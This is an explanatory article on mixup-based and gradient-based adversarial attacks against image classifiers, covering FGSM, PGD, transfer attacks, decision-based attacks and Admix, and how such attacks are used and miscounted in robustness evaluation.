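# Mixup-based attacks on neural network classifiers and their role in robustness evaluation

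## Mixup, adversarial perturbations and how attacks are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Mixup trains such networks on blends of two pictures to improve their accuracy on pictures they have never seen. Researchers later used the same blending on trained classifiers, sometimes to see how they behave on blended pictures and sometimes to help construct small, hard-to-see changes that make them err. Both uses are called "mixup attacks", and both produce figures that people read as measures of robustness, a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input. How well such a figure measures robustness depends on what the attack altered, by how much, and how the experimenters counted errors.

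### The mixup rule

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the rule. Take two training examples at random, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$. Here $x$ is the list of pixel values and $y$ is the label, written as a list with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The network then trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

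Suppose a picture has three pixels. A cat has the values (200, 40, 90), a dog has (100, 240, 90), and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The mixed image is then (170, 100, 90), and its label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an ordinary label is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a mixed label, the loss is the average of this term over the two classes, weighted by their shares of the label. A network that outputs 90% cat and 10% dog has a loss of 0.76 on this example, while one that outputs 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the output towards the proportions of the blend.

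Mixup draws the weight from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, which is symmetric on the interval from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. With a small $\alpha$, most draws fall close to 0 or 1, so most mixed images are nearly one of the originals, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the method becomes ordinary training. With a large $\alpha$, most draws fall near one half. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, while large values made the network fit even its training data poorly.

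Zhang and colleagues proposed mixup to address a weakness of ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training examples and therefore constrains the network only at those points. A network with about as many parameters as there are examples can memorise them, even when the labels are random, and its behaviour on other inputs is then unpredictable. The usual remedy is data augmentation, such as flipping, rotating or rescaling images, but this requires someone to know which changes preserve the class, and it supplies no examples between classes. Mixup supplies them for any kind of data, on the assumption that the label should change linearly with the input. Zhang and colleagues defend linearity as one of the simplest behaviours available, but it is a modelling choice, and a 70/30 blend of a cat and a dog may not deserve a 70/30 label.

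Mixup reduced the test error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. A further comparison on CIFAR-10 tested the effect of blending the labels. Ordinary training gave an error of 5.18%, blending the images but keeping only the label of the image with the larger share in the blend gave 5.17%, and full mixup gave 4.24%. Each figure is for the better of two settings of weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. Much of the benefit seems to depend on blending the labels along with the images, which some of the attacks don't do.

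Mixup also changes which function minimizes the training loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this with an input that takes only the values −1 and 1, where the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters at 1. Under ordinary training, a logistic model, whose predicted probability is the S-shaped curve $\sigma(b + wx)$, matches both frequencies exactly with $b = 0$ and $w = \log 3$. Mixup adds examples in between, and their average labels lie on the straight line from 1/4 to 3/4. The S-curve deviates from that line, so the gradient of the mixup loss with respect to the slope is positive at the ordinary solution, and mixup training produces a flatter curve.

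### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$ and a loss $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker maximises the loss instead of the number of errors because the loss has a gradient to follow, while the error count jumps straight from 0 to 1. If the loss on the true class is high enough, another class must have a higher score.

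Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers state budgets as fractions of that range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 on the two CIFAR collections and 4/255 on ImageNet. Budgets of this size rest on the assumption that such small changes don't alter the true class. The blend of cat and dog above far exceeds these budgets, since it moves the second pixel by 60 levels, and it also deliberately adds content from another class.

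In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute the effect of changing each pixel by only a few levels to the large number of pixels in an image. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own weight's sign, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of $\epsilon = 4/255$, the score grows by about 24, though no pixel changes visibly.

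The same reasoning yields the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear, and for a linear function the best move within the budget is to push every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

This costs a single gradient calculation. Its weakness is the linear approximation, which gets worse with distance from $x$.

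Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method; most later work calls it I-FGSM. With step size $s$,

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x .$$

Clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level per step and chose the number of steps so that the image could reach the $\epsilon$ limit.

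*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps this update but starts from a random point $x_0$ within the budget around $x$. When the budget limits the largest pixel change, projection is the same operation as clipping. An attack that always starts from $x$ climbs to a single local maximum of the loss, which may be a poor one. With random starts, the attacker can repeat the climb and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 starts on each of a few images. The final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima.

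PGD is also the basis of a defence called adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarially perturbed inputs so that it resists them. For each training example, an inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and an outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input.

### White-box and transfer attacks

Each of these formulas needs the gradient of a network, but the attacker may not have access to the network under attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defence to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, may change and knows. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), and the budget usually fixes what the attacker may change. Without a stated threat model, they argue, a claim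 of robustness is either impossible to refute or refutable by any experiment.

A white-box attacker knows the target model and uses its gradients to fool it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the surrogate model, and then tries the perturbed image unchanged on another, the victim model. This can work because networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. A model that resists white-box attackers also resists attackers who know less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

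Many small steps make I-FGSM strong on the surrogate but tend to hurt its transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put this down to overfitting: the image climbs into some local maximum peculiar to the surrogate, where other networks see nothing amiss. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, accumulates gradients from step to step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

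with $g_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = x$. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it stops one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the rest. With $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM; with $\mu = 1$, the value Dong and colleagues settled on, every past gradient counts equally. The accumulated direction swings about less and can carry the image past a poor local maximum. They set $s = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so a budget of 16 levels and ten steps gives 1.6 levels per step, and the image cannot leave the budget even without clipping.

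Dong and colleagues also compared searching for an adversarial image to training a network. In this analogy, the surrogate models correspond to the training data, and transfer to a new victim model corresponds to accuracy on new data. If the analogy holds, techniques that help networks generalise should also help attacks transfer. Mixup is one such technique, and this analogy led to its use in attacks.

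### Success rate, robust accuracy and gradient masking

The success rate of an attack is the share of attacked inputs that the victim model misclassifies. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, computes it over every attacked image, including those the victim already misclassified before the attack. If a victim classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack that changes nothing scores 20%. An attack that fools the victim on 300 of those 800 images, and leaves the other 200 misclassified, scores 50%, although it succeeded on only 37.5% of the images the victim originally classified correctly.

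Papers differ in how they count images that the model misclassified before the attack, as Carlini and colleagues note. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking only images that all seven of their models classified correctly. Success rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers treated misclassified images the same way, or if the attacked models made very few errors before the attack.

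Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation within the budget. The total includes images it already got wrong, because a change of zero is within the budget too. Computing the exact figure is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives only an upper bound, since the attack may have missed a perturbation that would cause an error. If a first attack leaves 55 images out of 100 correctly classified and a second one breaks 5 of those, the bound drops from 55% to 50%, even though the classifier is the same. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, takes its bound from AutoAttack, a fixed set of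 strong attacks. A transfer attack also gives an upper bound, but usually a looser one, because it doesn't use the victim's gradients.

The bound can be very loose under gradient masking, when gradients do not lead the attack to errors that exist within the budget. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a defence masks its gradients if the gradient at an input does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Overconfidence alone can cause this. If the network's probability for the correct class rounds to exactly 1, the loss and its gradient round to 0, and FGSM or PGD has no direction to follow.

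*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs of gradient masking. Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks, so a defence is suspect if FGSM does better against it than I-FGSM. White-box attacks should beat transfer attacks, which use less information. A larger perturbation budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. Random search within the budget should not find errors where gradient-based attacks found none. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and concluded that seven seemed strong because of gradient masking.

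The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For instance, if a defence transforms each input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws instead of relying on a single draw. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

### Three procedures called "mixup attack"

The name "mixup attack" covers three different procedures.

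- **Mixed images as tests.** The experimenter blends two images, shows the blend to a finished classifier and, in the version that Zhang and colleagues used, records a "miss" when the answer names neither parent's class.
- **Mixing inside the gradient.** In Admix, from Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, the attacker blends a small portion of an add-in image (an image from another class) into the image under attack before each gradient calculation, keeps the original label, and sends the victim only the original image plus a perturbation within the budget.
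- **Imitating a mixed image's features.** In the Mixup-Attack of Xu and Ghamisi, the attacker perturbs an image so that its features, the values a network computes in its inner layers, come to resemble those of a mixed image.

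## Interpolated images as test inputs

The most direct way to use mixup on a trained classifier is to run it on blended images. Zhang and colleagues did this with two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained with mixup. They blended random pairs of training images and counted a prediction as a miss if it matched neither parent image's class. The mixup network missed less often. Its gradients with respect to the input were also smaller at the same blends, so its output changed more gradually between the two parent images. The paper charts both results but does not state the miss rates.

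This definition of a miss is lenient, because a prediction avoids being counted as one even if it matches only the parent that contributed 5% of the blend. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would still miss about 81% of the time, so the test can distinguish a working network from a broken one, but it can't show whether the network weighs the two parents sensibly. The comparison also favours the mixup network, which had trained on blends of this kind, made from the same images, under a loss that penalises any probability given to a third class. Its lower miss rate shows that the training had its intended effect, but not whether the network also resists adversarial perturbations.

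### The right answer for a blend

For an image that blends 60% cat and 40% dog, "cat" is a defensible answer because the cat has the larger share. The mixup label, which assigns a probability of 60% to cat and 40% to dog, is also defensible. One could also want the classifier to show low confidence in every class, since no real photograph looks like this.

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, explain why the data can't determine how most blended images should be labelled. They call the set of valid inputs, those to which a class applies, the data manifold. The true labelling exists only on this manifold. Most blends of two photographs lie outside it and have no true label, so the mixup label is a decision about how the network should behave on them.

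A blend of two images can land back on the data manifold and be a valid example of a class that its mixup label doesn't match. Guo and colleagues call this manifold intrusion. In their handwritten-digit examples, an equal blend of a "1" and a "5" can look like an ordinary "8", but its mixup label is half "1" and half "5". They prove that intrusion makes the mixup rule inconsistent with the data. A valid example has exactly one class, so its true label puts all the weight on that class, while the mixup label splits the weight between the parents' two different classes. No classifier can output both labels for the same input, and a network that trains on both will fit the original data less well. In experiments with a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training data, Guo and colleagues observed that mixup does harm when $\alpha$ is badly chosen, and they suspect that intrusion explains much of this harm.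 Their variant of mixup trains an additional network to choose blending weights that avoid intrusion.

*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that blends can also contradict each other. Suppose four training examples of four different classes lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4. The outer two and the inner two have the same midpoint, 2, so mixup gives one input two labels that have no class in common.

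People don't reliably see the two parents either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), annotators assigned probabilities to the classes they saw in mixed images, often including classes that neither parent belonged to. In the miss test, a network that answers "8" to the blend of "1" and "5" agrees with a human reader but still scores a miss. Without human labels for the blends, the miss rate includes both these cases and real confusion.

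### Why plain blending is weak within a small budget

The correct label for a blended image is no longer in doubt if the blend stays within a small perturbation budget around the original image. But a blend that small hardly changes the classifier's output, as a linear example with two classes shows.

Let the classifier choose the first class when its score is positive and the second when it is negative. The image $x$ has the score $a = 3$, and the add-in image $x'$ has the score $-b = -1$. The score of a blend is then

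$$s(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x') = \lambda a - (1-\lambda) b,$$

which reaches zero at $\lambda = b/(a+b) = 0.25$. The add-in image has to make up three quarters of the blend before the answer changes.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the two images differ by at most 0.8 in any pixel, blending changes a pixel by at most $(1-\lambda) \times 0.8$. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore limits the share of the add-in image to about 4%. The score falls by 4% of the distance from 3 to −1, or about 0.16, to about 2.84.

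FGSM changes the score far more with the same budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, FGSM moves the score by $8/255 \times 0.05 \times 3{,}072$, or about 4.8, lowering it from 3 to −1.8. FGSM needs only about 5 of the 255 levels to change the answer, while the blend needs 153 levels in the pixel where the images differ most.

The blend is a weak attack for two reasons. It moves each pixel in proportion to the difference between the images, so the pixel with the largest difference reaches the perturbation limit while most of the others barely move. Its direction also depends on the two images and not on the classifier's weights, so many pixels move the score the wrong way and cancel the effect of others. Moving every pixel by 0.8 in the best direction would change the score by 123, whereas replacing $x$ entirely with $x'$ changes it by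 4.

Deep networks aren't linear, so the exact ratio won't carry over to them, but FGSM's linear approximation is most accurate over distances this short. A classifier that keeps its answer when an attacker blends in 4% of another image has passed an easy test, which is very little evidence of its robust accuracy. With 60% of another image blended in, a changed answer may not be an error. Large blends instead show where the classifier switches from one class to another and which other classes it predicts along the way.

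### Interpolation inside decision-based attacks

The point where the label switches is useful in decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the label the classifier returns, with no access to gradients or the loss. At that point, the attacker can learn something about the orientation of the class boundary by checking whether a small change to the image flips the label. Far from the boundary, the attacker learns nothing from small changes because the label stays the same.

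Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it:

1. Start from an image that already gets a wrong label. For an untargeted attack this is random pixel noise, and for a targeted attack it is a picture of the target class.
2. Add a small random change, adjusted so that the distance to the original image stays the same.
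3. If the label is still wrong, move a small fraction of the way towards the original, which amounts to blending a little of the original into the current image.
4. Keep the result if the label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous image and try another random change.

The attacker tunes the size of the random changes so that about half of them preserve the wrong label. The path therefore follows the class boundary instead of running straight from one image to the other. In one targeted run, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

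The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of good gradient attacks. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, its median squared change per pixel value was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, a gradient attack that steps towards the nearest class boundary, and $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the attack of Carlini and Wagner. The Boundary Attack needed far more computation, using about 1.2 million predictions per image, while DeepFool used about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations.

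The Boundary Attack needs those extra queries, but gradient masking does not stop it. Brendel and colleagues attacked networks with defensive distillation, a defence that pushes the output probabilities to 0 and 1 and so makes the gradient of the loss vanish. FGSM failed on these networks. The Boundary Attack still succeeded, though its median squared change on CIFAR-10 rose from $0.56 \times 10^{-5}$ without the defence to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ with it. The defence made the attack somewhat harder, but much less so than FGSM's failure would suggest.

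*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduces the number of queries and searches the straight line between two images. Given the original $x$ and an image with a wrong label, the attacker tests the midpoint. If its label is still wrong, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the original. Otherwise, it lies in the other half. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

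From the boundary point $x_t$, the attacker then estimates which way the gradient points. This takes a batch of $B$ slightly changed copies $x_t + \delta u_k$, where each $u_k$ is a random direction of length 1. Let $\phi$ be 1 if a copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one. The average

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_k)\, u_k$$

leans towards the directions that preserve the wrong label. Chen and colleagues prove that its expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as $\delta$ shrinks. They also subtract the average of $\phi$ from each term to reduce noise. The attacker takes a step in the estimated direction, halves it until the label is wrong, and searches the line to the original again. Batches start at 100 copies and grow as the attack goes on. In the version that limits the largest pixel change, clipping towards the original takes the place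 of blending.

Chen and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the largest change to any pixel in an image, converted to a 0–255 scale. Each figure is the median over images after 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 queries.

| Network and goal | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 32 / 27 / 5 | 6 / 2 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 97 / 74 / 10 | 34 / 7 / 3 |
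| ImageNet, untargeted | 67 / 60 / 8 | 15 / 4 / 2 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 157 / 152 / 83 | 84 / 56 / 23 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises Euclidean distance rather than the largest pixel change, but HopSkipJump also achieves smaller Euclidean distances. For the untargeted attack on the same CIFAR-10 network, its median distance was 0.56 against the Boundary Attack's 2.78 after 1,000 queries, and 0.13 against 0.27 after 20,000. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of CIFAR-10 images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to match that.

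The targeted attacks start from a real picture of another class, as a mixup blend does, and are much slower than the untargeted ones, which start from a blend of the original with random noise. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the starting picture, which can lead the search into a poor local minimum. This fits the linear example, where the boundary on the line between two real images lies far outside any small budget. Interpolation finds the boundary quickly, but the attack gets close to the original mostly by using the estimated gradients.

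Another option is to blend only those parts of the images that people barely notice. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *F-mixup*, split each image into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The attacker removes a band of frequencies from the image under attack and fills the gap with the same band from an add-in image:

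$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{stop}(x) + \mathrm{pass}(x').$$

Here "pass" keeps only the chosen band and "stop" keeps everything else, so the perturbation is $\tilde{x} - x = \mathrm{pass}(x' - x)$. Plain blending scales down the whole difference between the images, whereas F-mixup keeps one band of it at full strength and drops the rest. Most of a natural image's energy is in the low frequencies, so exchanging a high band changes the pixels relatively little.

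F-mixup works only if networks rely on the fine detail that people ignore. Li and colleagues argue that networks do rely on it, and that deeper networks rely on it more. They compared F-mixup with FGSM, plain mixup and two query-based attacks on a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network, and report large advantages over existing methods. Like the Boundary Attack, F-mixup needs only the predicted label. Some later transfer attacks also mix frequencies, but inside the gradient calculation.

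### Generating test images between classes

Software testers also use interpolation, but to create new images close to a class boundary, however far these are from any existing image. Blended pixels look like a double exposure, so recent tools instead blend latent codes, which are lists of numbers that a generator network turns into images. An image generated from a blend of two codes can show a single coherent object with features of both classes.

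Interpolated images easily produce high error rates, but these rates are hard to interpret. In *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025) present ARGUS, a tool that encodes an image, blends in 10% to 30% of the code of an image from another class, and decodes the result. They made 30,000 variants of each of ten original images per dataset. The classifiers' error rates on these variants ranged from 21%, for a small digit classifier with 10% blended in, to 63%, for a 50-layer ImageNet network with 30% blended in.

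These figures assume that every variant still belongs to the original class. Ten raters judged how closely the variants resembled the originals, but they didn't say which class they saw, and they didn't rate the ImageNet variants, which had the highest error rates. Duan and colleagues also tested no variants with a weight of zero, so some of the errors may come from encoding and decoding alone. The original labels were at least useful for training, which is some evidence that they are correct. Adding 1,000 variants to the training data raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 85.2% to 88.0%, while adding 1,000 real images from the test set raised it only to 85.7%.

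The best-designed study in this area is *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, by Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024). They compared their tool, Mimicry, with two earlier ones on five datasets, gave each tool the same query limit, and asked people which classes they saw in the results. Mimicry starts from a generated image and takes the classifier's second most likely class as its target. It then blends the image's latent code with one for the target class, using a separate weight for each layer of the generator so it can mix shape and colour in different proportions. An evolutionary search, with up to 15,000 predictions per image, looks for weights that make the classifier assign the two classes equal probability.

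Mimicry's images mostly stayed on the intended boundary. The original class dropped out of the classifier's top two for at most 7% of them, with the highest rate on ImageNet. The corresponding figure for Sinvad, an older tool that adds random noise to latent codes, was 59%. About 20 people per dataset also marked every class they recognised in ten images from each tool, and their answers were less clear-cut.

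| Dataset | Saw any listed class | Saw the original class | Saw the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.5% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94.4% | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 86.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71.1% | 18.8% | 6.4% |

On the MNIST digits, both people and the classifier were divided almost evenly between the two classes, so the classifier's uncertainty looks like a reasonable response to ambiguous images. On ImageNet, people recognised some class 71% of the time but one of the two intended classes only 25% of the time, so nearly half of the answers seem to have named a third class. This resembles manifold intrusion, although here a generator blends the images. The sample was small, with ten images per tool and dataset, and all the classifiers had the same architecture. Weißl and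 colleagues consider a direct comparison with adversarial attacks inappropriate because their tool creates new inputs to test generalisation, while attacks alter existing inputs to test robustness.

A follow-up, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), uses a binary search to find the smallest share of the rival class that changes the prediction. Annotators then judged whether each image was still a plausible member of its class. Out of 25 images per dataset, they accepted 11 on MNIST, 23 on FashionMNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. So even with the smallest share, people rejected more than half of the MNIST images that the classifier appeared to misclassify.

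Merabishvili and colleagues raised these numbers by first pulling both latent codes towards the generator's average code, which makes the images more typical and less varied. When they kept 60% of each code's distance from the average, 20, 24 and 17 images passed. They tried 455 starting codes to get the 20 valid digits, and they report the ratio, 4.4%, as a fault detection rate. It can't be compared with the 63% from ARGUS, which is a share of all blended images, with no check that the label still held. The 4.4% is a share of starting codes and includes only images that people accepted.

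## Admix: mixing another image into the gradient calculation

If blended images are used only to calculate gradients, nobody has to decide which label the victim model should give them. Wang and colleagues first tried this with ordinary mixup, following the analogy between attacks and training. When that failed, they revised the method into Admix.

### Why ordinary mixup failed

Wang and colleagues added mixup to MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, and computed the gradients on Inception-v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. Mixup lowered the attack's success rate on this surrogate from 100% to 71.8%. Transfer to other models hardly changed. The success rate rose from 43.6% to 44.2% on Inception-v4 and fell from 42.4% to 41.1% on Inception-ResNet-v2. Averaged over six victim models, mixup raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

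Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that mixup treats both images alike, so the added image can make up a large share of the blend. The gradient then describes how the network responds near the blend, and the best direction there may be a poor one for the original image.

The second reason is that a blended label can mislead the attack. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score for class $k$ is $p_k - \tilde{y}_k$, the predicted probability minus the share of that class in the label. To raise the loss, an attack tries to move each score in the direction of this difference. Suppose the attacked image is a cat, and the network outputs 60% cat and 30% dog for an equal blend of it with a dog image. With the label "cat", the differences are −0.4 for cat and +0.3 for dog, so the attack lowers the cat score and raises the dog score, as it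 should. With a half-and-half label, they are +0.1 and −0.2, so the attack makes the image look more like a cat to the network.

To separate the two causes, Wang and colleagues tested two intermediate attacks. Mixup with the original label did better than ordinary mixup, so blending the labels weakens the attack. In training, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues got almost no benefit from blending images unless they also blended the labels. Admix with blended labels did better than both versions of mixup, which suggests that the share of the add-in image matters even more than the labels. Admix with the original label did best. The evidence is less clear for the share than for the labels, because Admix also averages over dimmed copies of each blend, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether their mixup versions did the same. If they didn't, some of Admix's advantage comes from the dimming.

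### How Admix works

Admix keeps the outer loop of MI-FGSM and changes only the gradient. The perturbation budget is 16 of the 255 pixel levels, and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels each. At each step $t$, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw three add-in images at random from other classes.
2. Add a fifth of each add-in image $x'$ to the current image, and make five copies of the sum at different brightness levels: $\gamma_i(x_t + \eta x')$, with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\gamma_i = 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \tfrac1{16}$.
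3. For each of the 15 mixed images, compute the surrogate's loss with the original label $y$, and take its gradient with respect to $x_t$.
4. Average the 15 gradients:

$$\bar{g}_{t+1} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{x'}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_{x_t} L\big(f(\gamma_i (x_t + \eta x')),\, y\big).$$

5. Update the momentum and then the image as in MI-FGSM, with this average in place of the single gradient and $\mu = 1$.

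After ten steps, the attacker submits $x_{10}$. The mixed images serve only to produce gradients, and none of them is ever the output.

If a pixel has the value 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the add-in image has 0.9 in the same place, the sum is $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.78$. The five copies then have the values 0.78, 0.39, 0.195, 0.0975 and about 0.049. The other two add-in images supply five values each. If the sign of the momentum is positive for this pixel, the step raises it from 0.6 to about 0.606. After ten steps it must lie between 0.537 and 0.663. Adding the second image moved the pixel by 0.18, or 46 levels, which is nearly three times the budget, but that shift was used only in the gradient calculation.

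Unlike mixup weights, the weights 1 and 0.2 don't add up to 1. Before dimming, the add-in image accounts for a sixth of the total weight, and it can never outweigh the main image. Mixup blends of two images all lie on the line between them, whereas Admix blends can lie anywhere in a triangle whose third corner is the all-black image. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and Shan, 2021) points out that the addition can also push pixels past the maximum value. With $\eta = 0.2$ the highest possible value is 1.2, and halving it gives 0.6, so only the undimmed copy can be out of range.

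The five copies don't contribute equally to the average gradient, because the gradient is with respect to $x_t$ and the chain rule multiplies each copy's gradient by its $\gamma_i$. If the network's gradients were equally large at every brightness level, the undimmed copy would contribute 52% of the average and the darkest copy 3%.

Admix requires no more knowledge of the victim model than other transfer attacks do, but it needs a supply of other images. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023) note in *The Ultimate Combo* that attackers typically take these from the batch of images they are already attacking.

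### SIM as a special case

The five brightness levels come from an earlier attack, the scale-invariant method (SIM). Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, wanted the benefit of attacking several surrogates at once without training them. They argue that if a transformation leaves the loss nearly unchanged, the network combined with the transformation works as another classifier of similar quality, an approach they call model augmentation. To find a suitable transformation, they multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss of four networks. It stayed nearly constant between 0.1 and 1.3. SIM's darkest copy uses a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the range they tested, so their argument doesn't quite cover that copy.

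When $\eta = 0$, the add-in images drop out of the Admix formula, the three sets of five copies become identical, and Admix reduces to SIM. Comparing Admix with MI-FGSM therefore measures the combined effect of dimming and mixing, and only a comparison with SIM can show the effect of mixing alone.

### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images, from 1,000 classes, as Lin and colleagues, who had chosen images that nearly all the tested models classify correctly. Mistakes the models make without an attack therefore hardly inflate the success rates. Four of the seven models were trained normally: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a 101-layer ResNet. The other three had ensemble adversarial training, which takes its perturbations from several other networks. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attacks computed on Inception-v3.

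| Tested model | MI-FGSM | Ordinary mixup | SIM | Admix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 100.0 | 71.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 69.4 | 82.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.4 | 41.1 | 67.3 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 62.7 | 75.2 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained (ens3) | 13.1 | 13.5 | 32.5 | 39.0 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained (ens4) | 12.8 | 13.4 | 30.7 | 39.2 |
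| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 6.2 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 19.2 |

On Inception-v4, Admix gained 39 points over MI-FGSM. SIM alone gained 26, so mixing added at most 13. On the ens3 model, the difference between Admix and SIM was 6.5 points. The paper's discussion gives a larger difference, 39.0% against 30.7%, but its table lists 30.7% as SIM's result on the ens4 model, where Admix reached 39.2%.

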